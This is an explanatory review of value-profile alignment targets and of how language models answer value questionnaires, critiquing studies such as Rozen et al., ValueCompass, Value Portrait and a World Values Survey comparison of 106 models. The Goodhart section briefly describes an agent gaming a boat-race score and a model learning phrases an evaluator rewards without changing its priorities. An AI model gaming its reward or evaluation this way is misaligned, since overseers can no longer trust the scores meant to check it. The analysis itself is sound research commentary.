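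Klingefjord and colleagues also object to averaging because it discards information about which values suit which circumstances. People often disagree about values because they live in different circumstances, such as alone in a city or with a large family in a small town. The researchers also think that people's values improve as they learn, and that an average would hold everyone to the middle of the range even though some have learned more than others.

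A developer could avoid averaging by giving each country or user a separate target, since Yao and colleagues' method can take any target. But one person's ranking is too noisy to use this way, and it leaves out everyone else the assistant's actions affect. A user who puts power first and universalism last would get an assistant that readily helped them at other people's expense. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the general question of whether alignment should consider only the user or also other people's goals and well-being. Gabriel would extend the question to animals and people not yet born, who cannot be surveyed.

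So personal targets need limits that come from another source. Gabriel considers the existing agreement on human rights, which people endorse for different religious and philosophical reasons, and the principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society or their own moral beliefs. He also discusses voting and public debate. Surveys can contribute to these, for example by showing how widely people share a value, but they can't replace them.

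### The same weights, opposite actions

Even if everyone agreed on one profile, a developer would still have to turn it into decisions. The simplest way is to give each possible action a score:

score of an action = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + w₁₀ × s₁₀

Each w is the weight of a value, taken from the survey. Each s is a judgement of how the action affects that value, scored +1, 0 or −1 as in Yao and colleagues. The survey provides no information about s, because its respondents never saw the action.

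In one question from Yao and colleagues' dataset, a parent asks how to track their daughter's phone. An assistant might explain how to install a tracking app or suggest asking the daughter to share her location. Suppose the profile gives benevolence a weight of 5 and self-direction and security 4 each, and no other value is at stake. Two readers, Anna and Ben, label the responses.

| Reader and response | Benevolence (5) | Self-direction (4) | Security (4) | Score |
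|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: explain the app | +1 | −1 | +1 | 5 |
| Anna: suggest asking her | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ben: explain the app | −1 | −1 | 0 | −9 |
| Ben: suggest asking her | +1 | +1 | 0 | 9 |

Anna thinks that a caring parent would want the app and that the daughter will be in danger if she refuses to share her location. Ben thinks that secret tracking is a betrayal and that it won't make the daughter safer, because she will leave the phone at home once she finds out. Their weights are identical, but Anna's labels favour explaining the app, while Ben's labels favour asking the daughter.

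If Anna changes her mind only about whether tracking is kind, the app's score falls from 5 to −5 and she picks the other response. Changing the weights has much less effect. With Anna's labels, the weight of self-direction would have to rise above 6.5 to reverse her choice, but the PVQ scale stops at 6, so a more precise survey would not help Anna and Ben agree.

Where readers do agree on the labels, the weights may hardly matter. With Yao and colleagues' labels for the hitman question, quoting prices beats the warning only if

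achievement > 2 × conformity + 2 × security + benevolence

On a scale from 1 to 6, this requires a rating near 6 for achievement and near 1 for the other three. Almost any human profile would lead to rejecting the price list.

A profile does make a difference when everyone agrees on which values the actions serve and those values conflict. For example, an assistant could keep warning an adult about a dangerous hobby, which serves security, or give the information and leave the choice to them, which serves self-direction. A country's ranking of those two values is relevant to which the assistant should do. How many real requests are like this is an empirical question, and the labelling in *Value FULCRA* suggests that agreement can't be assumed. Yao and colleagues describe the task as "ambiguous". When they gave GPT-4 the same task with different instructions, its labels were about 75% consistent.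 That was at least as consistent as the labels from the human annotators, all of whom had at least a master's degree in psychology.

Ratings are also unreliable as weights because the numbers on the answer scale are arbitrary. An action that serves two values rated 3 scores 6, while an action that serves one value rated 5.5 scores 5.5. If the researcher numbers the same six labels from 0 to 5 instead of 1 to 6, the scores become 4 and 4.5, and the second action ranks higher. Centred scores are even worse as weights, because every value below the respondent's average gets a negative weight and an action loses points for serving it. None of this matters for describing how people differ, which is what the scales are for.

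A weighted sum also assumes that a person can always trade one value against another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. That person may find neither option better, but also not find them equally good. If the options were equally good, a small bonus for moving would decide the choice, and for many people it wouldn't. A weighted sum always produces either a winner or a tie, so it cannot represent this kind of choice.

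Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-stage description of human decisions, in which people evaluate the options by several standards, weigh those standards against one another as far as the context allows, and then decide. A value inventory is relevant to the weighing, but it measures only how important each value is to a person in general, and people weigh values differently when buying groceries than when facing a moral dilemma. Evaluation can also be complicated. To judge whether an action is helpful, for instance, one has to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action brings them closer to it.

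The strongest defence of profiles is that language models can supply the missing judgements. Models learn from text how people use words like "helpful" and "loyal", and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that they may approximate the meanings of many such concepts. Yao and colleagues rely on this when they train a model to label responses. With such a labeller, a profile can guide a system in cases that no survey mentions. But the labeller then settles disagreements like Anna and Ben's, so its labels need at least as much scrutiny as the survey's ratings. Publishing the ten weights without the labeller leaves out most of what determines the system's behaviour.

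### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. Gabriel describes a well-known case in which an artificial agent, trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing computer game, went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The score had been a reasonable sign of good racing until the training rewarded the score itself.

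A mild form of the problem arises even without training. Suppose a developer tests many versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest benevolence score. If the score's reliability across those versions is 0.6, then on the usual assumptions the winner's real advantage is 60% of its apparent one, because the highest scorer has probably also been lucky. Training is riskier because it can reinforce anything that raises the score, including things unrelated to benevolence. The correlations between people's value scores and their behaviour come from respondents who weren't rewarded for particular answers, so they don't show whether the scores would still predict behaviour if such rewards were introduced.

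Questionnaires are especially easy to game because a model can learn the answers. Scoring ordinary responses, as Yao and colleagues do, makes gaming harder but does not rule it out. In their experiment, the same evaluator supplied the training reward and measured the model's values afterwards. A better score could therefore mean that the model had come to act on different priorities, or that it had picked up phrases the evaluator rates highly. They also asked people and GPT-4 to compare the responses, which separately checks the quality of the responses but not the value scores.

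Every training target has this weakness, including the preference labels that value profiles are meant to replace. A profile has a small advantage over a reward model, because a model that matches the profile cannot improve its score further, while a reward model always leaves room for a higher one. The model may still have matched the profile in the wrong way, so the developer also needs evidence of transfer.

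### Norms for a role and values for a context

The objections to value profiles matter less if the alternatives are no better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the most common alternative, which is to aim at satisfying people's preferences. They call preference a "thin" concept because it shows which option someone favors but not why, so it gives little guidance when the options are new. Preferences also change over time and depend on context and on other people. In RLHF, annotators judge how well a response does something specific, such as following instructions, rather than expressing a general preference.

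A value inventory does better on the first point because it names reasons like loyalty and social justice, but it loses much of their meaning by reducing each to a number. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up the same critique and adds that preference data give a model a snapshot that does not update as users and the world change. A survey profile has the same problem, though it should go out of date more slowly because adults' priorities are fairly stable.

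Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with the norms of its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and having everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those norms. This addresses the difference between a person's values and an assistant's. It also allows people who disagree about how to live to agree on how a tutor or a medical adviser should behave. The proposal is a research agenda, so a developer who accepts it must still find out what the norms are and how to test for them. A value survey could help the negotiators by showing where their priorities differ.

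Klingefjord and colleagues keep values as the target but define them differently. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they treat a value as a criterion for choosing that is not merely a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might want it to be open and to be quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects a value. They argue that single words such as "freedom" are too vague to judge a model's behaviour by, and show that "honesty" covers several distinct values. One person might attend to how strong the evidence is for a claim, another to how listeners could misunderstand it, and a third to whether the words feel true to who they are.

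In their method, a chatbot interviews people about how a model should answer a particular question and writes each person's value on a card that lists what to pay attention to. Other participants then read a short story about someone who moves from one value to another and say whether the person became wiser. The result is a "moral graph", a network of values in which each link means that most participants judged one value wiser than another in a given context. A trial with 500 Americans used three questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and produced 85 values and 100 links.

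They also set out six criteria for an alignment target, by which they mean something developers can use to train a model. The same criteria can also apply to a Schwartz profile, as in the middle column here.

| Criterion | Schwartz profile | Moral graph in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained: gives clear guidance | Ten or nineteen numbers, with no contexts | Each card lists what to attend to and each link has a context |
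| Generalizable: carries over to new situations | Broad by design, but needs a judgement in each case | Participants chose cards from other questions as often as from their own (38% each) |
| Scalable: gets wiser with more participants | Gets more precise, not wiser | A value common among women who had considered abortion rose in the ranking |
| Robust: resists outside influence | Random samples help, but people may answer to look good | People who began with slogans felt as well represented as others |
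| Legitimate: those affected endorse it | Samples can be representative, but nobody is asked about AI | 89% thought their value ended up in a fair position |
| Auditable: people can inspect it | Scores are easy to inspect, the labelling of actions less so | Each value can be traced to what participants said |

The moral graph gives much more guidance than a profile in the situations it covers, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from the percentages. GPT-4 conducted the interviews. It also wrote the stories, with instructions to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants who agreed that the character had become wiser may have been responding to the storytelling. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model could bias the method. They had not tried the method outside the United States, where agreement might be harder to find. Gabriel's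 point that people can be mistaken also applies to agreement about which value is wiser. The satisfaction figures cover only the process and the graph, and the team had not yet found out whether users would prefer a model trained on the graph.

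## What happens when language models answer value questionnaires

A developer who wants to compare a model with a target profile usually starts by giving the model a questionnaire written for people. This is simple to do, but small decisions about how to administer the questionnaire change the scores, and a score that has a settled meaning for a person may mean something else for a model.

### Giving the questionnaire to a model

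The researcher puts the instructions, items and answer scale into a prompt and asks the model for a number. Chatbots often reply to questions about their values by explaining that they are AI systems and have none, so the prompt usually asks for only the rating. This produces a complete set of scores, but it also prevents the model from replying that an item does not apply, which might be the most accurate answer to an item about wealth or religious faith.

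The researcher must then decide how to read the answer. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then picks one. At a temperature setting of 0, it always picks the most probable token. At higher settings, less probable tokens come up more often, so the same question can get different answers. A researcher who reads the written answers has to repeat the questionnaire many times to see how much they vary. If the model's provider reveals the probabilities, the researcher can average over them instead:

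expected score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 6 × P(6)

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "like me" (5) and 0.4 to "a little like me" (3). At temperature 0 it answers 5 every time and looks certain, but its expected score is 4.2.

Researchers can give a model all the items in one prompt or each item in a separate conversation. In one prompt, the model's earlier answers can influence its later ones, as can happen when a person fills in a questionnaire. Separate conversations prevent this, but they make it less clear that the 57 answers to a PVQ-RR describe a single respondent. Researchers can also shuffle the items, reverse the answer scale and reword the instructions to see whether the scores change.

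Models also differ from most human respondents in that they may have encountered the questionnaire before. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological tests given to language models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn that a model trained on the test items may reproduce memorised patterns. The Schwartz inventories, their scoring keys and their typical results are easy to find online.

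### Whether the answers resemble one person's

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) asked whether the answers a model gives within one conversation could have come from one person. They gave the PVQ-RR to six models from 2023 and 2024, with all 57 items in a single prompt. They ran each of five prompts 300 times per model at each of two temperatures, 0 and 0.7.

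The basic prompt contained only the instructions. The other four told the model to answer as a person with a given title and surname, a person of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby, a character the model had invented earlier, or a person who holds one particular value. Rozen and colleagues call the last method "value anchoring". They took the anchors, such as "obeying all rules and laws", from another questionnaire that covers the same 19 values.

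With the basic prompt, GPT-4 ranked the values very differently from people. It ranked conformity to rules first, while people ranked it 16th, and it ranked caring for people close to oneself 18th, while people ranked it first. With value anchoring, the models' rankings correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 with the human ranking from the 49 cultural groups.

These correlations are less impressive than they look. A ranking that put people's top seven values first, their middle nine next and their bottom three last, with the order random within each group, would have an average correlation of 0.84 with the human ranking. The models differed from people in some consistent ways. With value anchoring at temperature 0, all six ranked care for nature between 4th and 10th (people rank it 12th) and tolerance in the top three (people rank it 6th). The questionnaire can also fail to separate a model's highest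 priorities. When GPT-4 answered under different names at temperature 0, six values tied at 0.66 above its average, probably because it gave nearly all of their items the top rating.

To test for the circular structure, Rozen and colleagues correlated the 19 scores across the 300 runs for each prompt, drew the usual map and aligned it with the human map. They then summed the squared distances between each value's positions on the two maps, so 0 would be a perfect match. These are the results at temperature 0.7.

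| Model | Basic | Name | Demographic details | Invented character | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

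Value anchoring gave the best fit, or tied for it, in five of the six models. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours on the circle scored nearly as high, and scores fell with distance from the anchor. The prompts did not describe how a person who obeys every rule feels about novelty, so the models must have learned a good deal about which values go together.

But the researchers created the differences between the simulated respondents by choosing anchors from all around the circle. The result shows that a model can work out the rest of a person's profile from one value, but not that the model has a profile of its own.

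The poor fit with the basic prompt is also weaker evidence of incoherence than it seems. The circle comes from differences between respondents, so there would be little reason to expect one if a single person filled in the PVQ-RR 300 times and the answers varied only through slips and changes of mood. With the basic prompt, the models also gave inconsistent answers to items that measure the same value, which is a more serious problem because even a single respondent should answer those items consistently.

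### Comparing models with what people want from an assistant

In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) avoided one objection to value profiles by asking people what they want from an AI assistant rather than for their own lives. They listed 56 of Schwartz's values and asked 112 people how far AI assistants should align with each one, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with "irrelevant" as another option. Each participant considered an assistant helping with healthcare, education, collaborative writing or public-sector finance. The participants lived in seven countries, with four people for each combination of country and situation.

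Shen and colleagues had five models rate the same values. They gave each model eight versions of every question, varying the wording and order, and averaged the results. People endorsed more of the values than the models did. For example, people often endorsed national security, which the models largely rejected.

Shen and colleagues then reduced each average to "agree" or "disagree" and calculated an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 0.529 across the seven countries, and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, averaged 0.405. All five models scored lowest for India.

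An F1 score of 0.529 does not mean that the model and the people agreed on 53% of the values. Shen and colleagues coded "disagree" as 1 and "agree" as 0. With that coding, the usual formula measures only how well the rejections match:

F1 = 2 × values both reject ÷ (values people reject + values the model rejects)

If people reject 10 of the 56 values and a model rejects 20, with 8 in common, F1 is 16 ÷ 30, or 0.53. But the people and the model agree on 42 of the 56 values, or 75%.

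The models and the people may also have answered different questions, which could explain part of the gap. People judged what an assistant should value, while the models, judging by a sample prompt, were told "Suppose you are from the United States" and asked how strongly they agreed with each value. Comparisons between countries are also uncertain, because the average of four people's answers has a standard error of half a standard deviation.

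The participants' written comments are perhaps more useful to a developer than the scores. Many called ambition, wealth, religious devotion and enjoying life irrelevant to AI because it is not human. When asked what an assistant should uphold, 28 said it should remain subordinate to people, 27 mentioned fairness or avoiding bias, and 19 mentioned trustworthiness. Human control over AI has no real counterpart among Schwartz's values. The nearest item, "obedient", is about a person meeting obligations.

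### 106 models on the World Values Survey

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison, between 106 models and about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. The study put 242 of the survey's questions, on religion, politics, economics and social life, to each model in 625 situations, for a total of about 150,000 queries per model. The situations were every combination of five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk in the community and position in a hierarchy.

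The World Values Survey is not a Schwartz inventory, so the researchers assigned each of its questions to one or more of the ten Schwartz values and converted the answers to numbers from 0 to 1. For the question of how important friends are in the respondent's life, "very important" counts as 1, "rather important" as 0.66, "not very important" as 0.33 and "not at all important" as 0. A person's score for a value is the average over the questions assigned to it. For models, the researchers used the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers.

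Each person therefore becomes a point with ten coordinates, and each country is a cloud of such points. Each model is also a cloud, with one point for every situation. Zhang and colleagues measured how far apart two clouds are with the Wasserstein distance, which takes account of both position and shape. If the clouds are roughly bell-shaped, it separates into two parts:

squared distance = squared distance between the averages + difference in spread

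The largest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even the most similar country. On average, 91.9% of the squared distance came from differences between the models' average answers and people's. If the models' answers varied around their averages in the same way as people's, the distance would shrink by only about 4%.

Zhang and colleagues also grouped the respondents into five clusters. Most of the leading models were closest to the smallest cluster, which contains 10.5% of respondents and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. This table shows how far some of the models and that cluster are from the average of all respondents.

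| Model or group | Distance from the human average | Three highest values |
|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.41 | Hedonism, power, benevolence |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | Achievement, stimulation, conformity |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.64 | Stimulation, achievement, conformity |
| Smallest human cluster | 0.69 | Stimulation, power, self-direction |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 | Stimulation, universalism, achievement |
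| GPT-5 | 0.97 | Stimulation, hedonism, universalism |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | Universalism, hedonism, benevolence |

The models' answers also varied little, and 11 of the 21 representative models varied less than the people of any country. Zhang and colleagues call the whole pattern "value crystallization", meaning that training condenses the variety of human values into a narrow, idealised core. They suggest that human feedback rewards the most positively framed values, and that more capable models have better-formed cores. The evidence in their table for the last claim is mixed. The closed models vary more on average than the open ones, which anyone can download. The two Claude models are the most recent in the table, yet their answers vary the most and are closer to the human average than those of most other closed models.

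### How much depends on the translation

Zhang and colleagues used a majority vote of five language models to decide which values each survey question expresses. All five models assigned the question about friends to stimulation and conformity, although Schwartz's theory places concern for close friends and family under benevolence. The researchers treat a unanimous vote as a sign of high confidence, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. Four of the five models were also among those whose values the study measured.

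The human results provide a better test, because decades of research show roughly what they should look like. In Zhang and colleagues' table, respondents as a whole score highest on universalism, power and conformity. In the 49 groups that took the PVQ-RR, power came last. The differences between the samples are too small to explain a move from last to second, so the translated scores probably don't measure what a Schwartz inventory measures.

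The models' results are another reason to doubt the translation. Stimulation is the highest value for nine of the twelve closed models in the table. When Rozen and colleagues gave the PVQ-RR to older models, stimulation never ranked above 10th of 19 with either the value anchors or the names. The newer models may differ from the older ones, but the translation could also produce this result, since any model that answers "very important" to the question about friends gets the maximum stimulation score on it.

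The large share due to the averages has another possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues did not centre the scores, so the distance includes any general tendency to endorse things more strongly. Suppose a model scores 0.3 higher than the average person on all ten values, which is about one step on a four-point question. Its distance from the human average is

√(10 × 0.3²) = 0.95

This is the same as GPT-4o's distance, yet the model would have the same priorities as the average person, and centring would reduce the distance to zero. A uniform shift cannot be the full explanation, because the values that the models rate highest differ from those that people rate highest. But the 91.9% could reflect any mixture of different priorities and a different way of using the scale.

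Models also look more unusual when compared with countries than when compared with individuals. Zhang and colleagues report an average distance of 0.527 between people, which is greater than the distance between the two most dissimilar countries. The centre of the smallest human cluster is further from the human average than either Claude model is. A model can therefore be outside the range of national averages and still answer much as many individuals do. It is harder to argue that GPT-5 answers this way, and harder still for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

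The finding that models vary less than people comes from an unequal comparison between the spread across a country's people and the spread of a single model across 625 situations. One Norwegian in 625 situations would probably also vary less than the population of Norway. Using answer probabilities to calculate an expected score narrows the models' spread further, because it leaves out the randomness of individual answers, which remains in the human data.

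Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use language models in place of human survey respondents. That advice is sound whether the models differ from people in their priorities or only in how they answer, because a simulated survey would give wrong results in either case. The claim that models have a shared set of values outside the human range needs better evidence. The most direct test would be to give the same models a Schwartz inventory and compare centred scores.

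### Order, wording and repetition

All of these comparisons assume that a model's answers depend on what the items mean. In 2023, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail badly. They gave models questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and found that the answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options. When they randomised the order, the answers moved towards what random choice would produce.

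A hypothetical model illustrates how a bias toward the first option affects a value profile. The model picks whichever option comes first on 40% of items, and on the rest it rates benevolence 5.5 and power 2.0 on average.

| Order of the answer scale | Benevolence | Power | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 5.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| "Not like me at all" first | 3.7 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| "Very much like me" first | 5.7 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
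| Average of both orders | 4.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

Reversing the scale moves the kindness and power scores by two points each, more than most differences between human groups. Centring removes this shift, but neither centring nor averaging the two orders restores the original gap between the scores. The model therefore appears to distinguish less between kindness and power than it does on the items it responds to.

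Centring protects less with the World Values Survey, where the answer scales vary from question to question. A bias towards the first option would raise a value's score on some questions and lower it on others. The 625 situations in Zhang and colleagues' study would not reveal this bias, because they vary the circumstances but not the order of the options.

Models have changed a lot since 2023, so the effect's size then is a poor guide to its size now. A developer can easily measure the current effect by giving a model the same inventory twice, with the response scale reversed the second time.

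Repeating the same question is a much easier test. When Shen and colleagues ran a subset of their prompts ten times each at a low temperature, the answers varied by less than 5%. The model was consistent when the prompt stayed the same, but a model that strongly favoured the first option would pass this test too. Averaging over eight versions of a prompt, as they did in the main study, gives a steadier score. But an average near neutral could mean that the model was neutral every time or that it agreed with half the versions and rejected the rest, so researchers should also report the spread.

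Changing how a questionnaire is presented can affect some results but not others. Rozen and colleagues tried giving the two Llama models one item at a time instead of the entire questionnaire. The correlations with the human ranking did not change significantly, but the fit to the circle sometimes did. With names at temperature 0.7, it improved from 0.57 to 0.37 in the smaller model and worsened from 0.44 to 0.69 in the larger one. Developers can therefore rely on the questionnaire more for the broad order of a model's values than for how those values relate to each other.

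Zhang and colleagues found that the situation described in the prompt also affects the scores. Social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values, and hierarchy affected six. Power, stimulation and hedonism changed most, while universalism and benevolence changed least. Telling the models to reason step by step also changed the scores, but the largest average change was only 0.056 on the scale from 0 to 1.

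These shifts in a model's answers are not necessarily errors, since people under economic pressure may also answer differently for good reasons. But values in Schwartz's sense apply across situations, so if a model's score for power depends on whether the prompt mentions a boss, giving it the questionnaire once is a poor guide to how it will answer elsewhere.

### Whether stable answers would be values

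Zhang and colleagues define a model's values as a stable preference structure that lies behind its judgements in many contexts. They would therefore say that a model has values if it passes all these tests and gives the same profile in every order, wording and situation. Their definition doesn't require consciousness, and it resembles how psychologists infer people's values from answers and actions without observing them directly. Ye and colleagues similarly use words like "personality" and "values" for regular patterns in a model's output and make no claim about its inner experience.

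The evidence from value anchoring gives this reading some support. A model that had only memorised typical answers could not easily adjust 18 other scores to fit the one value in its prompt, so something more organised must produce those scores.

On the other reading, the model is imitating the kind of person who would give those answers. Ye and colleagues describe an unresolved debate over whether the questionnaires capture meaningful patterns within models or only "sophisticated statistical mimicry". Value anchoring fits the imitation reading at least as well, because the same model produced convincing profiles for both a rule-follower and a thrill-seeker. If one of the profiles were the model's own, it would most likely be the one it gives without an assigned character, but in Rozen and colleagues' study that profile was often the least human-like. Newer models may have a more settled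 default, but Zhang and colleagues could still shift most of the values of two small models with a prompt alone.

A model that consistently scores high on benevolence may have a stable preference for it, or may only have learned how a kind respondent fills in a form. Stable scores are compatible with both readings, since a reliable score need not be a valid one. The readings differ in what they predict outside the questionnaire, for example when a user asks for help with a plan that would hurt a friend and never mentions values. A preference for benevolence should also show in the model's response to that request. If the model has only learned how to fill in the form, it may help with the plan and still score 5.5 on benevolence.

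## Measures built from what language models write

Several research teams have built measures from realistic conversations instead of questionnaires written for people. These measures avoid some weaknesses of the human inventories, but researchers still need separate evidence that a score taken from text measures values.

### Realistic items tested on people

Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, kept Schwartz's ten values and replaced the items. Their 104 queries were opening messages that users had sent to chatbots, posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and letters to the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five responses to each query, making 520 items. In one item, a step-parent asks whether it was wrong to make a seven-year-old finish a video game level he wanted to give up. The response says that perseverance matters but forcing him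 could put him off.

Most earlier datasets rely on annotators or a language model to label the values a text expresses. Han and colleagues instead asked 681 people how similar the responses were to their own thoughts, using the six answer labels of the PVQ. They then had the same people fill in the PVQ-21. If people who score higher on benevolence also tend to rate a response as more like their own thoughts, the response counts as a benevolence item. Ratings of the video game response correlated at 0.32 with benevolence scores, 0.30 with universalism and −0.32 with achievement.

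This ties each item to values that psychologists have already measured in people, which none of the other methods here does, but the link is weaker than it looks. Han and colleagues tested 5,200 pairs of item and value, with about 46 people rating each item, and kept correlations that were statistically significant and stronger than 0.3 in either direction. With so few raters, about 4% of unrelated pairs would pass by chance, so chance alone could produce up to about 220 of the 549 correlations that passed.

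One response, about a vegetarian who does most of the cooking, correlated at 0.35 with power and at 0.32 with benevolence. Power and benevolence are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, so it should not correlate positively with both. Testing the items on a second group of raters would show which correlations are real. Some of the real correlations are probably stronger than they appear, because the PVQ-21 is the least reliable of the main inventories.

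Han and colleagues report high internal consistency when models answer the items, with Cronbach's alpha ranging from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power. But with 50 items for a value, an average correlation of 0.06 between items is enough to produce an alpha of 0.76.

They also applied their test to samples from two older datasets. Only 5% of the ValueNet items and 10% of the *Value FULCRA* items matched their original labels. Han and colleagues attribute the mismatches to the annotators' biases and stereotypes, but the test can also reject a correct label. For example, any reader would call a response benevolent if it urged the user to visit a sick friend, but if nearly everybody finds it very much like their own thoughts, the ratings hardly vary and can't correlate with anything.

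For the same reason, the benchmark covers the priorities on which people differ and leaves out whatever almost everyone endorses. A developer may care more about those shared minimum standards, such as refusing to help someone hurt a friend.

### What 44 models answered

Han and colleagues gave the items to 44 models, using three wordings of the question and both orders of the answer scale, and centred the scores. Most models put benevolence, security and self-direction highest and tradition, power and achievement lowest. People, on average, also put benevolence and self-direction near the top and tradition and power near the bottom, but they rank security lower than the models do.

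Within a family, larger models scored much higher on some values than on others, while smaller models scored nearly the same on all of them. Larger models may have stronger priorities. Smaller models may also be more influenced by the order of the options, which would even out their scores. Comparing each model's answers in the two orders would help separate these explanations. Neither explanation would show whether larger models are better at recognising values in a text, which is a different skill.

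When Han and colleagues told GPT-4o to prioritise benevolence, its benevolence score rose by only 0.11, while its security score rose by 1.08. They conclude that the model lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. Alternatively, the benevolence score may have started too high to rise much, or some of the items may be mislabelled.

GPT-4o also answered as different kinds of people. It scored 0.58 higher on tradition as a man than as a woman, whereas in the European Social Survey women score 0.11 higher than men. The gap in hedonism between its left-wing and right-wing characters was 0.74, compared with 0.03 among real respondents. A researcher who used the model to simulate a population would carry these stereotypes into the results.

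*Value Portrait* is still a questionnaire, in which the model rates how similar a response written by GPT-4o is to "your own thoughts". The situations are more concrete than the portraits in the PVQ, and the model is less likely to have memorised them, but a model that has learned to endorse kind-sounding text would score well here too. Researchers can only find out how a model responds to the step-parent's question by having it write a reply.

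### Five factors from model text

In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) score the models' own replies. They also drop Schwartz's list because he designed it for people. They start from an old idea in personality psychology that if a trait matters to people, their language will have words for it. A researcher can therefore collect those words from a dictionary and see which ones go together. Ye and colleagues use text written by language models instead of a dictionary.

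One program broke the text into short statements that reflect a value, such as a wish to take on a project independently. A second program, Kaleido, named the values behind each statement. Combining these names with those from an earlier study and merging near-duplicates produced a list of 123 values.

Next, they wrote one request for advice per value, such as whether to choose a career the user loves or one that pays well. They put all 123 requests to 33 models under 21 instructions, making 693 simulated respondents. A language model trained to rate values then scored the replies. Principal component analysis, a method that finds groups of scores that rise and fall together, produced five factors.

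| Factor | Some values that belong to it | Cronbach's alpha | Weight in predicting safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | equity, empathy, teamwork | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Risk-taking | challenge, boldness, adventure | 0.92 | −0.74 |
| Rule-following | realism, order, responsibility | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Self-competence | confidence, impact, proactivity | 0.76 | −0.89 |
| Rationality | objectivity, evidence, logic | 0.72 | 0.77 |

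Rationality is the most useful addition. None of Schwartz's ten values correlates with it above 0.47, yet most users want an assistant to pay attention to evidence. Honesty is included under social responsibility and again has no score of its own.

Twenty of the 21 instructions were to act as an assistant with a particular desire, such as to live an exciting life or to obey every rule, and 19 of those desires came from Schwartz's refined list. The instructions therefore created much of the variation that the analysis sorted into five factors. Risk-taking might be a smaller factor, or not a factor at all, among the 33 models with their ordinary instructions.

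The scores are fairly stable across very different prompts. For each of 17 models, Ye and colleagues compared a profile based on ordinary value questions with one based on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The average correlation was 0.87. It was at least 0.88 for 14 of the models, but only 0.19 for Mistral 7B v0.1.

### Whether the five factors predict safety

Ye and colleagues claim that their system predicts a model's safety better than Schwartz's does. They gave models prompts from SALAD-Bench, a collection of safety tests, and scored the values in the replies. A simple classifier then used the value scores to predict which of two models scored higher for safety on the benchmark.

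| Value system | Scores per model | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Five factors | 5 | 87% ± 9 |
| Schwartz, four broad groups | 4 | 81% ± 15 |
| Schwartz, ten values | 10 | 74% ± 16 |

The margins overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. If Schwartz's ten values do predict worse than his four groups, despite containing more detail, the likely reason is that a classifier with more inputs fits more of the noise when there are few models to learn from. The fairest comparison is therefore between the five factors and the four groups, which differ by six points.

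Predicting safety is also easier here than it usually is, because the value scores come from replies to prompts in the same benchmark that supplied the safety scores. When a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, a safety judge marks the refusal as safe and a value rater is likely to rate it as rule-following. The classifier may largely be matching two descriptions of the same behaviour. A stronger test would measure a model's values from its career advice and use them to predict how it handles dangerous requests.

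Another test measured how well each system reproduces the correlations among the 123 value words. On one fit index, where 0.90 is a customary minimum, the five factors scored 0.68, Schwartz's four groups 0.56 and his ten values 0.23. On a second index, where lower is better, the five factors did worst, at 0.12 compared with 0.10 and 0.11 for the other two. None of the three describes the data well. Schwartz's values were at a disadvantage because a program had assigned the 123 words to them by similarity of meaning.

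### How many values a profile needs

Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) argue in *High-Dimensional Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* that any short list of values is too crude. Their system, UniVaR, turns a model's answers to value-related questions into a long list of numbers, which are learned from the answers and don't correspond to named values. This representation could show differences that ten scores would hide, for example between a model's answers in Chinese and in English. But a developer can't easily use it as a target, because nobody can say in words what raising one of the numbers would mean. The numbers might also partly reflect how a model phrases things rather than what it values.

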